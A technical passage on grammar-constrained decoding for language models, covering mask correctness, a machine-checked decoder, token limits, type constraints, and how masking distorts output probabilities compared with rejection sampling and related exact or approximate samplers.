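Suppose the bank's assistant has to write a JSON record with an amount and a currency, such as `{"amount":80,"currency":"EUR"}`. The grammar allows any whole number for the amount and either EUR or USD for the currency. The text so far is `{"amount":80`, and four tokens have probabilities worth considering:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can the text still become valid? | After masking |
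|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 40% | No, the currency is missing | 0% |
| `,"` | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| ` euros` | 20% | No, this isn't part of a number | 0% |
| `0` | 10% | Yes, the amount becomes 800 | 25% |

The token `,"` doesn't correspond to any single terminal, so the lexer has to process it one character at a time. The comma can't continue the number before it, and the quotation mark can't continue the comma, so both the number and the comma are finished. The quotation mark then starts a new terminal, which the lexer can only narrow down to `"currency"`, `"EUR"` or `"USD"`. The parser accepts a number followed by a comma and requires `"currency"` next, so the token is allowed.

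Software that only compared whole tokens with whole terminals would block the token `,"`. The model could write the comma and the quotation mark as two tokens instead, but models assign such non-standard splits a low probability. Geng and colleagues had the same problem with brackets, since a tokenizer may encode three opening brackets as one, two or three tokens. They suggested adding spaces to the grammar to force one bracket per token, but acknowledged that this was not a principled solution.

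Checking every token from scratch is slow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) timed several tools on simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, Outlines took around 15 seconds to compute each mask. Their own tool, GreatGramma, took 21 to 32 milliseconds, after two to four minutes of preparation per grammar. During preparation, it builds a table that lists, for each lexer state and token, the terminals that the token could complete or start. It then sorts these short sequences of terminals into those that the parser always accepts, those that it never accepts, and those whose validity depends on the parser's stack. Only the last group needs checking during generation. For example, a closing bracket is valid only if a matching bracket is open.

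Some languages violate the assumptions behind such tables. Lexers usually take the longest match, so they read the end of the Java type `List<List<T>>` as the bit-shift operator `>>`, but the parser needs two separate closing brackets. GreatGramma doesn't support grammars with this ambiguity.

### What a correct mask guarantees

Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs. A text $w$ is viable if $wu$ is in $L$ for some continuation $u$. A correct mask allows a token $v$ exactly when $wv$ is viable, and allows the output to end exactly when $w$ is in $L$.

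The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text is viable if $L$ contains at least one output, and each allowed token leads from one viable text to another. The output can end only at a member of $L$, so every output that ends on its own is valid. If every character is available as a token, the process also can't get stuck, because a viable text that is not yet complete always has at least one next character that keeps it viable.

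If the mask wrongly allows a token, the model can produce an invalid output or reach a partial output that no continuation can make valid. If it wrongly blocks a token, the finished output is still valid, but the model cannot produce some valid outputs.

### A machine-checked decoder

GreatGramma's method now has a machine-checked proof of correctness, which its authors believe is the first for any decoder of this kind. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, rebuilt GreatGramma's checker in Lean and proved that it meets the definition above, for ordinary tokens and for the end of the output. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

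- Every single character is also a token.
- No terminal is empty.
- The lexer and parser have no dead states, from which no valid text can follow.
- Some whitespace character always ends the terminal before it, and the parser ignores that character.

The last assumption, that whitespace can separate any two terminals, keeps the calculation finite. Infinitely many sequences of terminals could follow a given token, but under this assumption the lexer's current state restricts only the first terminal in each sequence. The checker therefore needs to look only one terminal beyond those that the token completes. Python and YAML may not satisfy the assumption, because whitespace has meaning in both languages.

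Bhat and colleagues proved all the assumptions for a simplified version of JSON, with the newline as the separator. A space would not work, because JSON strings can contain spaces. Anyone who wants the guarantee for another grammar has to prove the assumptions again. The theorem also takes the lexer and parser as given, so it doesn't prove that they match the grammar the engineer wrote. The verified code includes an exponential-time search, which makes the proof simpler but the code slower, so it can't directly replace a production tool.

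The proof attempt exposed a bug in GreatGramma's published design. The bug affects, for example, a terminal that consists of any number of repetitions of "ab" followed by "a", so that "a" and "aba" are valid but "ab" is not. After reading "ab", the lexer is back in its initial state. The published design allowed the output to end in that state because an empty text also leaves the lexer there, so the design would have accepted "ab". Bhat and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate starting state to which the lexer never returns.

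The paper also recounts faults that Park and colleagues had found by testing other systems. XGrammar failed to compile the Java grammar, and crashed or looped forever on Python and Go. SynCode blocked valid tokens in Go, probably because it looks ahead by only a fixed number of terminals. Those tests date from early 2025, so current versions may behave differently. But Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, still describes existing tools as approximating the mask. Bouayad's decoder handles Python's indentation by keeping several possible readings of an unfinished token in parallel, and allows a candidate token if at least one reading remains possible. Bouayad argues that the decoder's masks are exact, but gives no machine-checked proof.

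### Outputs that never finish

A correct mask ensures that the text can always be completed, but not that the model will complete it. Services limit the number of tokens in a response, and a record cut off at the limit is usually invalid. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, measured this on 100 requests for JSON records, with a limit of 120 tokens. The table gives the share of outputs that were valid JSON:

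| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 63.7% | 56.4% | 93.6% |
| Guidance | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Outlines | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| SynCode | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Collura and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four existing tools helped the Llama models a great deal but made almost no difference to Qwen.

The remedy is to include the limit in the mask. Let $d(wv)$ be the smallest number of tokens that would complete the text after adding $v$, let $|w|$ be the number of tokens so far, and let $N$ be the limit. The mask then allows $v$ only if

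$$|w| + 1 + d(wv) \le N$$

Suppose the text so far is `{"a":{"b":` and three tokens remain. Writing `1` leaves two tokens, enough for the two closing braces. Opening another object with `{` also leaves two, but the text would then need three closing braces, so the mask blocks it. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) applies this check to LL(1) grammars, a simple class that includes JSON. Collura and colleagues extend the idea to all context-free grammars. Their software took an average of 0.3 seconds to prepare a JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes to prepare SQL, the database query language.

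Such a mask ensures that the record closes in time but may make its content worse. For example, a list of ten transactions could end after six because the tokens ran out. Kato and Tarashima therefore combine the mask with methods that explore several continuations and keep the best.

Raising the token limit is a simpler remedy, but Collura and colleagues report that going from 120 to 4,096 tokens barely increased the share of outputs that matched the requested schema, even when every output was valid JSON. They attribute this to models that keep opening new structures. That can't explain complete records that break the schema, because those outputs did not run out of tokens. In those cases, the tools must have enforced something weaker than the schema or computed the mask incorrectly.

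Models can also repeat themselves indefinitely. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a model that tried to write a comment in a language without comments. It first tried two slashes, which start a comment in many languages, but the constraint allowed only the first, because it could be a division sign. The model then tried two hyphens, which start a comment in the related language Lua, and the constraint again allowed only the first, as a minus sign. The model ended up writing an endless chain of subtractions, which the constraint never stopped because each line was a valid continuation.

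Softmax gives the way out of such a loop a positive probability at every step, but this doesn't ensure that the loop ends. If the chance of leaving were always 1% per token, the model would almost certainly leave within 1,500 tokens. But repetition tends to make further repetition more likely. If the chance of leaving is 1/4 in the first round and halves in each later round, the probability of never leaving is

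$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots \approx 58\%$$

Developers can prevent some loops by tightening the grammar. Outlines, for example, restricts optional whitespace in JSON to a single space, because models sometimes produced whitespace endlessly.

### What grammars cannot express

A fixed grammar for numbers can't prevent overdrafts, but an engineer can write a new grammar after looking up each balance. Geng and colleagues call this an input-dependent grammar. For a balance of 100, the rule for the amount could be "a digit from 1 to 9, optionally followed by one more digit, or 100", which allows exactly the whole numbers from 1 to 100. (The balance could still change before the withdrawal takes place.)

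Other rules depend on what the model has already written. A TOML configuration file may not define the same key twice, but no context-free grammar can require that an open-ended set of names all be different. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 32B write 1,000 TOML files without constraints. Of these, 102 were invalid, and 66 of the errors were conflicting keys. Type rules in programming languages raise the same difficulty, since whether `x + 1` is valid depends on how the program declared `x`. Biagiola and colleagues cite an estimate that about 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript are type errors and 6% are purely syntax errors.

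Enforcing a type constraint during generation requires a checker that works on unfinished programs. This is harder than checking a finished one, because later code can determine whether earlier code was valid. For example, a program may call a function that it defines further down. When the model writes the call, the checker can't verify that the definition will follow, so it must either allow the call and risk an invalid program or forbid such calls.

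Requirements on a program's behaviour, such as "the balance never goes negative", are even harder to enforce. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets such a requirement. A mask would also have to allow nearly everything until the model tried to end the program, because almost any unfinished program can still become correct. For example, if the model writes a withdrawal routine without a balance check, it could add a corrected routine later and use that one instead. The mask would therefore have to verify the whole program at once when the model tried to end it.

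### Scripts that cannot crash

Li and colleagues obtained a guarantee about how generated scripts behave by restricting the language they are written in. Their system writes new abilities for video game characters while people play, so nobody can correct a faulty script. The scripts are in sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which every variable has a declared type.

Their checker records the variables in scope and their types, and uses this record to generate small grammars as the script grows. After `local range: number =`, it allows only expressions that produce a number, built from variables and functions that exist at that point. If a token such as `({` extends past the end of the current rule, the software removes it, keeps the part that fits, and lets the model choose again under a rule that covers both parts.

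Li and colleagues prove that every finished script runs to its end without an error. To make this provable, they removed or limited anything that could cause a crash or an infinite loop:

- The language has no null values, recursive functions, or lists that change in size.
- A `while` loop stops after 100 rounds.
- Game events can trigger one another at most three levels deep.
- The 55 functions that connect scripts to the game accept any arguments of the right type.

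The proof does not establish that a script does what the player asked for, or that the model will finish writing it. In 80 runs of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with constraints, the only failures were scripts that reached the limit of 1,500 tokens. Without constraints, Qwen and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both failed more often, mostly by using undefined variables or incorrect syntax. But when Claude was allowed to correct its errors, it earned a top score for quality in 38 of 80 runs, compared with 33 for Qwen with constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the quality. The constraints slowed Qwen from 19 tokens per second to 8.

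### When constraints lower correctness

Biagiola and colleagues tested whether constraints help a model write programs that work. Six models wrote TypeScript functions with and without an existing type constraint. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests. The table shows the results for 159 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark at a temperature of 0.1, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint | Constrained runs that hit a time or token limit |
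|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |

The constraint lowered correctness for all six models. At higher temperatures, it helped the weakest models write more programs that compiled, but not more that passed the tests.

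Biagiola and colleagues explain this through the overlap between three sets of programs: those the model tends to write, those the language permits, and those the constraint allows. They call a good overlap "alignment", a term unrelated here to human values. The TypeScript constraint is incomplete, since it blocks some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it. When Gemma 2 2B wrote programs without constraints, 4,231 of them compiled, and the constraint would have rejected 982 of those.

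In one task, the model had to count even and odd palindromes. Without the constraint, it called `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits. With the constraint, it could write "is" but not the rest of the name, because no such function existed yet. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution sent the model into a loop.

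Unfinished programs explain only part of the loss, since Qwen lost 10 percentage points but only 3.5% of its constrained runs hit a limit. Some of the remaining loss came from crashes in the constraint software, and some from programs like the `isNaN` one.

Training can reduce the mismatch. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models with a reward for programs that the constraint accepts. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. Gemma 2 2B's two scores became almost equal, but mainly because its unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

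The other option is a complete constraint, which blocks nothing valid. TOML is simple enough for a complete grammar, although the grammar still misses conflicting keys. Biagiola and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks, then removed small features from the grammar to see how much an incomplete version would hurt. The table shows how often the file matched the reference exactly:

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
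|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. The largest model made almost none, so the grammar could barely help it.

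Forbidding the space before an equals sign does not limit what a file can express, but it nearly eliminated the 80B model's correct answers. About 97% of that model's runs hit the time or token limit, so it failed mostly by not finishing rather than by writing wrong values. Banning comments did no harm, presumably because the models rarely wrote any. The damage seems to depend on how often a constraint blocks what the model would otherwise write. An engineer can therefore estimate it by running the model without the constraint and counting how many of its valid outputs the constraint would reject.

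### Effects on answer quality

Outside programming, the evidence on whether format constraints reduce answer quality is thin and mixed. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compared models that wrote JSON freely with models under a JSON constraint. On a task about user records, first-attempt accuracy averaged 94.8% without the constraint and 92.9% with it. On a task about orders, it averaged 81.9% without and 78.6% with. Once models could repair their errors, the constrained versions were more accurate, with 100% against 94.8% for users and 83.3% against 81.9% for orders.

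The constraint affected the models behind these averages very differently. It helped weaker models, but Hermes 4 405B's first-attempt score fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. The model reached 100% after repairs, so it could produce the right records in the required format. The paper suggests that the constraint pushed the model away from the tokens it would naturally choose. This explanation fits the TOML results, though the benchmark didn't test it.

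Collura and colleagues found that SynCode lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. With Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced the share of SQL queries that returned the right result from 46.3% to 39.6%, but raised accuracy in translating drone instructions into temporal logic from 9.6% to 15.2%. Their own method improved both results, to 51.5% and 22.1%, but it also compares four candidate outputs during generation, and most of the improvement came from that search rather than from the constraint.

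## Sampling correctly from compliant outputs only

A correct mask ensures that every finished output is valid, but it also changes how often the model produces each valid output. Some outputs that the model would almost never write without the mask can become common. Several methods avoid or reduce this distortion, but they usually require more computation.

### The compliant distribution

Let $a(y)$ be the model's probability for a whole output $y$, and let $b(y)$ be 1 if $y$ satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The compliant distribution is

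$$g(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} a(y)\,b(y)$$

$Z$ is the acceptance rate (earlier $\alpha$), and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

A program that always returned the same valid record would also comply every time, so compliance alone doesn't single out $g$. Kim and colleagues choose $g$ as the target because it changes the model as little as possible. If the model assigns one valid output ten times the probability of another, $g$ keeps that ratio.

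It is also the closest compliant distribution to the model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $p$ be any distribution that produces only compliant outputs. For those outputs $a(y) = Z\,g(y)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{a(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g) - \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every $p$, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$ is zero only when $p = g$, so $g$ gives the smallest divergence. But $g$ keeps the model's bad preferences among valid outputs, and it excludes only the violations that the test $b$ detects.

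### How masking distorts the probabilities

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the distortion with strings of five bits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 at each position, which makes all 32 strings equally likely. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%, when sampling only from valid strings.

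A mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first bit, because either can begin a valid string. The model picks 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

In general, let $m_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step $t$. Rescaling divides by $m_t$ at every step, so masking produces a valid output $y$ with probability

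$$q(y) = \frac{a(y)}{m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n}$$

The mask removes half the probability at each of the last four steps of 00000, which multiplies the string's original probability of 1/32 by 16. It removes nothing for strings that start with 1.

Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, show the same effect in real code. A model had to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in that version:

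| Function | Model's probability | Exists in PyTorch 2.0? | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | 57.44% | No | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | 19.21% | Yes | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | 0.20% | Yes | 57.70% |

The mask allowed the token `matrix` because some existing functions start with it. It then blocked `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, so the model usually continued with `power`. The model gave the correct function about 96 times the probability of `matrix_power`. The compliant distribution would keep that ratio, but masking made `matrix_power` almost three times as likely as the correct function.

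If generation always finishes, the acceptance rate $Z$ limits the error that masking can introduce. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, because every $m_t$ is at most 1, and the increases add up to $1-Z$. The same is true of the compliant distribution, so the two can differ by at most $1-Z$ in the probability they give to any set of outputs. If a model complies 99% of the time without a mask, the error is at most one percentage point. In the five-bit example, the limit is 15/32, or 47 points, and the actual error for 00000 is 44 points.

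### The correct next-token rule

To sample from $g$ one token at a time, a decoder has to consider how likely each token is to lead to a compliant output. Let $h(w)$ be the probability that the model complies if it has written $w$ and continues without a mask. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next token is $v$, given that the whole output complies:

$$g(v \mid w) = a(v \mid w)\,\frac{h(wv)}{h(w)}$$

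When we multiply these factors over a whole output, each $h$ in a numerator cancels with the one in the next denominator. The last value of $h$ is $b(y)$ and the first is $Z$, so the product is $a(y)\,b(y)/Z$, which equals $g(y)$. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, identify this rule as a Doob h-transform, a technique from probability theory for conditioning a random process on a future event.

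In the five-bit example, $h(0) = 1/16$, because the next four bits must all be zeros, and $h(1) = 1$. Before the first bit, $h = Z = 17/32$. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1/16}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$$

Masking treats every positive $h$ as 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that the masked probabilities at a step are correct exactly when $h$ is the same for all allowed tokens. When the bank's assistant chose between withdrawals of 80, 100 and 120, both 80 and 100 were certain to comply, so deleting 120 and rescaling gave the correct probabilities. When the values of $h$ differ, the KL divergence between the masked and correct probabilities at that step is at most $\log(h_{\max}/h_{\min})$. For the first of the five bits, this bound is $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, and the actual divergence is 0.75.

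A branch can also have a low $h$ without having fewer valid endings. In another example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops with probability 10%. It starts with "b" 40% of the time and then completes "ba" with probability 1%. Masking produces "ba" in 40% of outputs, but "ba" has only $0.004/0.064$, or 6.25%, of the compliant probability.

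### Why the weights are hard to compute

The sum that defines $h$ is manageable if the model is Markov, meaning that the next token depends only on the previous one, and a machine with a few states can check the specification. Then $h$ depends only on the last token, the machine's state and the number of tokens left. A program can start at the end, where $h$ is 0 or 1, and work backwards, computing each value as a weighted average of the values one step later. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 10 states and 20 steps, this takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, which is practical.

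In a language model, the next token can depend on the entire text so far. Two texts that end in the same token generally have different values of $h$, so the program can't reuse its results and may have to consider nearly all of the roughly $10^{94}$ possible continuations.

Kim and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if P differs from NP, there is a quick model $a$ and a quick test $b$ for which no quick model that writes token by token has exactly the distribution $g$. Here "quick" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Standard language models are all quick in this sense. P differs from NP if some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

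The proof constructs a model that writes a random instance of a hard problem, followed by a random attempt at a solution. The test $b$ checks the attempt. Under $g$, an instance can appear only if it has a solution. If some quick model followed $g$ exactly, checking whether it gave an instance a probability above zero would quickly reveal whether that instance has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

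In this construction, even a correct mask would be infeasible to compute, because the hard problem is deciding whether a text can still become valid. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that the weights can be hard to compute even when the mask is trivial, for a specification that requires only that the output have an exact length.

Their proof uses a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables. The model writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, it ends the output, and otherwise it writes one more token first. The probability of the shorter length is then

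$$Z = \frac{\text{number of solutions to the formula}}{2^m}$$

For "($v_1$ or $v_2$) and $v_3$", three of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so $Z = 3/8$. Anyone who could compute $Z$ exactly for every such model could count the solutions of any formula. Computing $Z$ is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Pachet and Roy also prove that finding the most probable compliant output is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick way to guarantee finding it either.

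These theorems concern the worst case, and $h$ is easy to compute in some cases, such as the five-bit example. Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why models often miss an exact syllable count by one. That is doubtful, because a model that is only following a prompt does not compute $h$, and could miss the count even if $h$ were easy to compute.

### Rejection sampling

A sampler can follow $g$ exactly without knowing $h$ or $Z$. Rejection sampling draws a complete output without a mask, tests it, and starts again if it fails. The probability of rejecting $k$ outputs and then accepting $y$ is $(1-Z)^k\,a(y)\,b(y)$. Adding this up over all possible numbers of rejections gives

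$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-Z)^k\,a(y)\,b(y) = \frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{Z} = g(y)$$

The method needs $1/Z$ attempts on average. This is about two for the five-bit strings, 18 at the 5.7% acceptance rate of the eight-constraint prompts in Vasileva's test, and a million at an acceptance rate of one in a million. The number varies by chance, and at 5.7% about one run in twenty needs more than 50 attempts.

An average acceptance rate can make the number of attempts needed look too low, because some prompts are much harder than others. If half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 10% and the other half 1.4%, the average rate is 5.7%, but the average number of attempts is about 41.

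Long outputs take especially many attempts. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, consider a model with the same chance $p$ of an error at each of $d$ tokens. It needs about $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts to produce an output without errors. If $p$ is 1%, that is 152 attempts for 500 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000. Strict formats also cause many rejections. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 matched the required grammar.

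### Remembering dead ends

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that reduces the number of attempts while keeping the sampling exact. CARS records beginnings that can't lead to a valid output and excludes them from later attempts.

Suppose the first attempt at a five-bit string is 00100. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records that no valid string starts with 001. Excluding strings with that prefix, which have a total probability of 1/8, raises the acceptance rate from 53% to 61%. CARS also checks the alternatives to each token the model chose. It finds that no valid string starts with 01, and excluding those strings removes another 1/4 of the original probability and raises the acceptance rate to 85%. Removing invalid strings doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of valid ones, so the accepted outputs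 still follow $g$.

The table shows the average number of attempts in three of the paper's experiments. The first two required 100 valid outputs, and the XML experiment stopped after 2,000 attempts:

| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 XML files | Over 2,000 | Over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 different molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One database query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

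In the database task, 57.8% of the queries from CARS returned the right result, compared with 52.5% for masking. Both methods produced only valid syntax, so the difference comes from which valid queries each one tended to produce. Plain rejection scored nearly the same as CARS, at 57.6%, as expected, because the two methods sample from the same distribution.

CARS works poorly when few violations share a beginning. If a specification requires a particular word at position 20, for example, each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of ways to write the first 19 tokens. In one SQLite experiment, no exact method got 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

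### GUARD

Another way to reduce rejections is to start from a model that complies more often. Kim and colleagues call their version GUARD. They train a new model $a'$ to approximate $g$, then apply rejection sampling to $a'$. Training can't remove every violation, but the rejection step does. If $A$ is the acceptance rate of $a'$, the accepted outputs follow

$$g'(y) = \frac{a'(y)\,b(y)}{A}$$

This differs from $g$ unless $a'$ has the right ratios between compliant outputs. For any compliant output, $a'(y) = A\,g'(y)$. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives the paper's Theorem 2:

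$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log A$$

The first term on the right is the distortion of the final outputs. The second, $-\log A$, grows as the acceptance rate falls and more samples are needed for each accepted output. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the left-hand side in training lowers the upper limit on both. If training brings the left-hand side down to 1, the distortion is at most 1 and the acceptance rate is at least $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If $a'$ is the original model, there is no distortion, but the acceptance rate is $Z$.

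In one experiment, Gemma 2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of attempts from 435 to 2.4. In another, a version of GPT-2 had to give stories with negative openings a clearly positive ending, and GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Prompting the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the word tended to appear near the start and the texts were more alike. On a scale where 0 means no shared five-word phrases, the similarity between texts was 0.032 for the compliant distribution, 0.040 for GUARD and 0.156 for prompting. These changes count as distortion because Kim and colleagues took the unprompted model as $a$. An engineer who wants the prompted model's behaviour can define $a$ as the prompted model instead.

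GUARD is worth training only if it later saves more sampling than the training used. In the comparison for "amazing", each training method received 800,000 samples, from which plain rejection sampling would have produced about 1,840 valid texts. Training therefore makes sense for a specification that an engineer will use thousands of times, but not for a single request.

### Approximate samplers

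Several other methods keep the mask and try to correct its probabilities.

Some of GreatGramma's developers introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp. It starts by assuming that $h = 1$ for every text it hasn't examined, then lowers its estimates as sampling reveals dead ends. The estimates eventually approach the correct values, but early outputs can be badly distorted. Parys and colleagues attribute this distortion to the mask, which makes ASAp keep samples that CARS would reject.

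A decoder can also backtrack to an earlier token after finding a violation. In the PyTorch example, once the decoder finds that `matrix_rank` is forbidden, the correct probability of starting with `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. *AdapTrack* therefore keeps that token with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise chooses another. This corrects only for violations that the decoder has found. Compared with masking, *AdapTrack* improved HumanEval scores by up to 7.84% in relative terms.

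Melcer and colleagues' method also backtracks, and it usually keeps most of the text before an error. In one example, they asked Mistral 7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". With masking, the model wrote misspellings such as "computionl modeles", because it had already started words that it couldn't finish. A version of ASAp that restarted after every error had written only "History of Intelligence" when it reached its limit of 2,000 calls to the model. Melcer and colleagues' method produced a fluent paragraph, but it doesn't follow $g$ exactly. In one test with three-letter strings, its KL divergence was 0.154, compared with 0.384 for masking and 0.001 for the restarting version.

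**Markov chain Monte Carlo.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output $y$ and repeatedly propose a replacement $y'$. In their simplest version, each proposal is a completely new masked output, and the sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{a(y')\,/\,q(y')}{a(y)\,/\,q(y)}\right)$$

The unknown $Z$ cancels out of this ratio. In the five-bit example, $a/q$ is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string. The sampler always accepts a move away from 00000, but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 starts at 50% and falls to 26.6% after one step, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten, which is about 1/17. The sampler can take much longer to converge on real outputs, and the method doesn't indicate when to stop.

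**Bias correction from the parser.** Özgü and colleagues estimate $h$ with a small model called SHIM. They draw 1,000 outputs from the language model without a mask and record whether each one is valid. SHIM learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the current states of the lexer and parser, which the masking software already tracks. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's estimate. The estimate is imperfect because texts with the same parser state can have different chances of leading to a valid output. Training also needs valid examples, and if only 0.1% of outputs are valid, 1,000 outputs would contain about one.

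*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the language model itself while the mask is on. The reward is higher for outputs to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it can reconstruct the input. The training aims to produce useful valid outputs rather than to match $g$.

The table compares four of these approaches:

| Method | Guarantee about the distribution | Cost | Measured result |
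|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-aligned decoding (ASAp) | Reaches $g$ in the limit | 16.6 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking | Average KL divergence of 0.351, against 0.165 for masking |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Gets closer to $g$ with more steps | Up to one extra generation per step, often for ten steps | Tests based on its outputs reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, against 28.3% for masking |
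| Parser correction (SHIM) | None | 1,000 samples per grammar, then 2.5 seconds per output | Average KL divergence of 0.038, against 0.165 for masking |
| Reinforcement learning (GrammarRL) | None | Training for each grammar, then the same as greedy decoding | Average gain of 9.8 points over masking on three language tasks |

The ASAp and SHIM figures come from the same 14 small grammars. Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 outputs per grammar, so they did not test it at convergence. They also calculated the divergence only over valid outputs that appeared in 1,000 unmasked samples. That can miss the worst distortion, which affects outputs the model would rarely write without a mask, like `matrix_power`. SHIM's advantage was less consistent on database queries, where the version in the table was closer to $g$ than masking on three of the four tested but further away on the fourth.

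Some specifications have no mask to correct because there is no simple way to tell which tokens remain safe, as when a neural network classifies texts as toxic or non-toxic. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) estimates $h$ by sampling a possible continuation and using the classifier's gradient (how its rating responds to small changes) to predict the ratings of similar texts. More than 95% of the outputs complied with requirements on toxicity, sentiment and topic, but the method does not guarantee compliance or the right distribution.

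Following $g$ more closely also doesn't always produce better answers. Tuccio and colleagues compared GrammarRL with importance sampling, which draws ten masked outputs and weights them to correct the mask's bias. On translating English into written signs with a one-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding under the mask scored 33.9 out of 100, importance sampling 30.2 and GrammarRL 55.4. On classifying scientific abstracts, importance sampling did best, with 44.2 against 40.0 for GrammarRL. Their importance sampling favoured outputs from which the model could reconstruct the input, so the comparison doesn't test $g$ alone. But a small model may give high probability to wrong answers, and a sampler that follows its probabilities faithfully will reproduce those errors.

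## Generating programs until a verifier accepts one

Since a mask can't enforce a contract on a program's behaviour, an engineer can let a language model finish the program, run a verifier on it, and release it only if the verifier accepts it. This resembles rejection sampling with a stronger test, except that the model receives the verifier's error messages before it tries again.

### The loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for tasks in which a model receives a formal specification and has to return a program together with a proof that the program meets it. Their procedure works as follows:

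1. Fix the specification in a template file that has gaps for the code and the proof.
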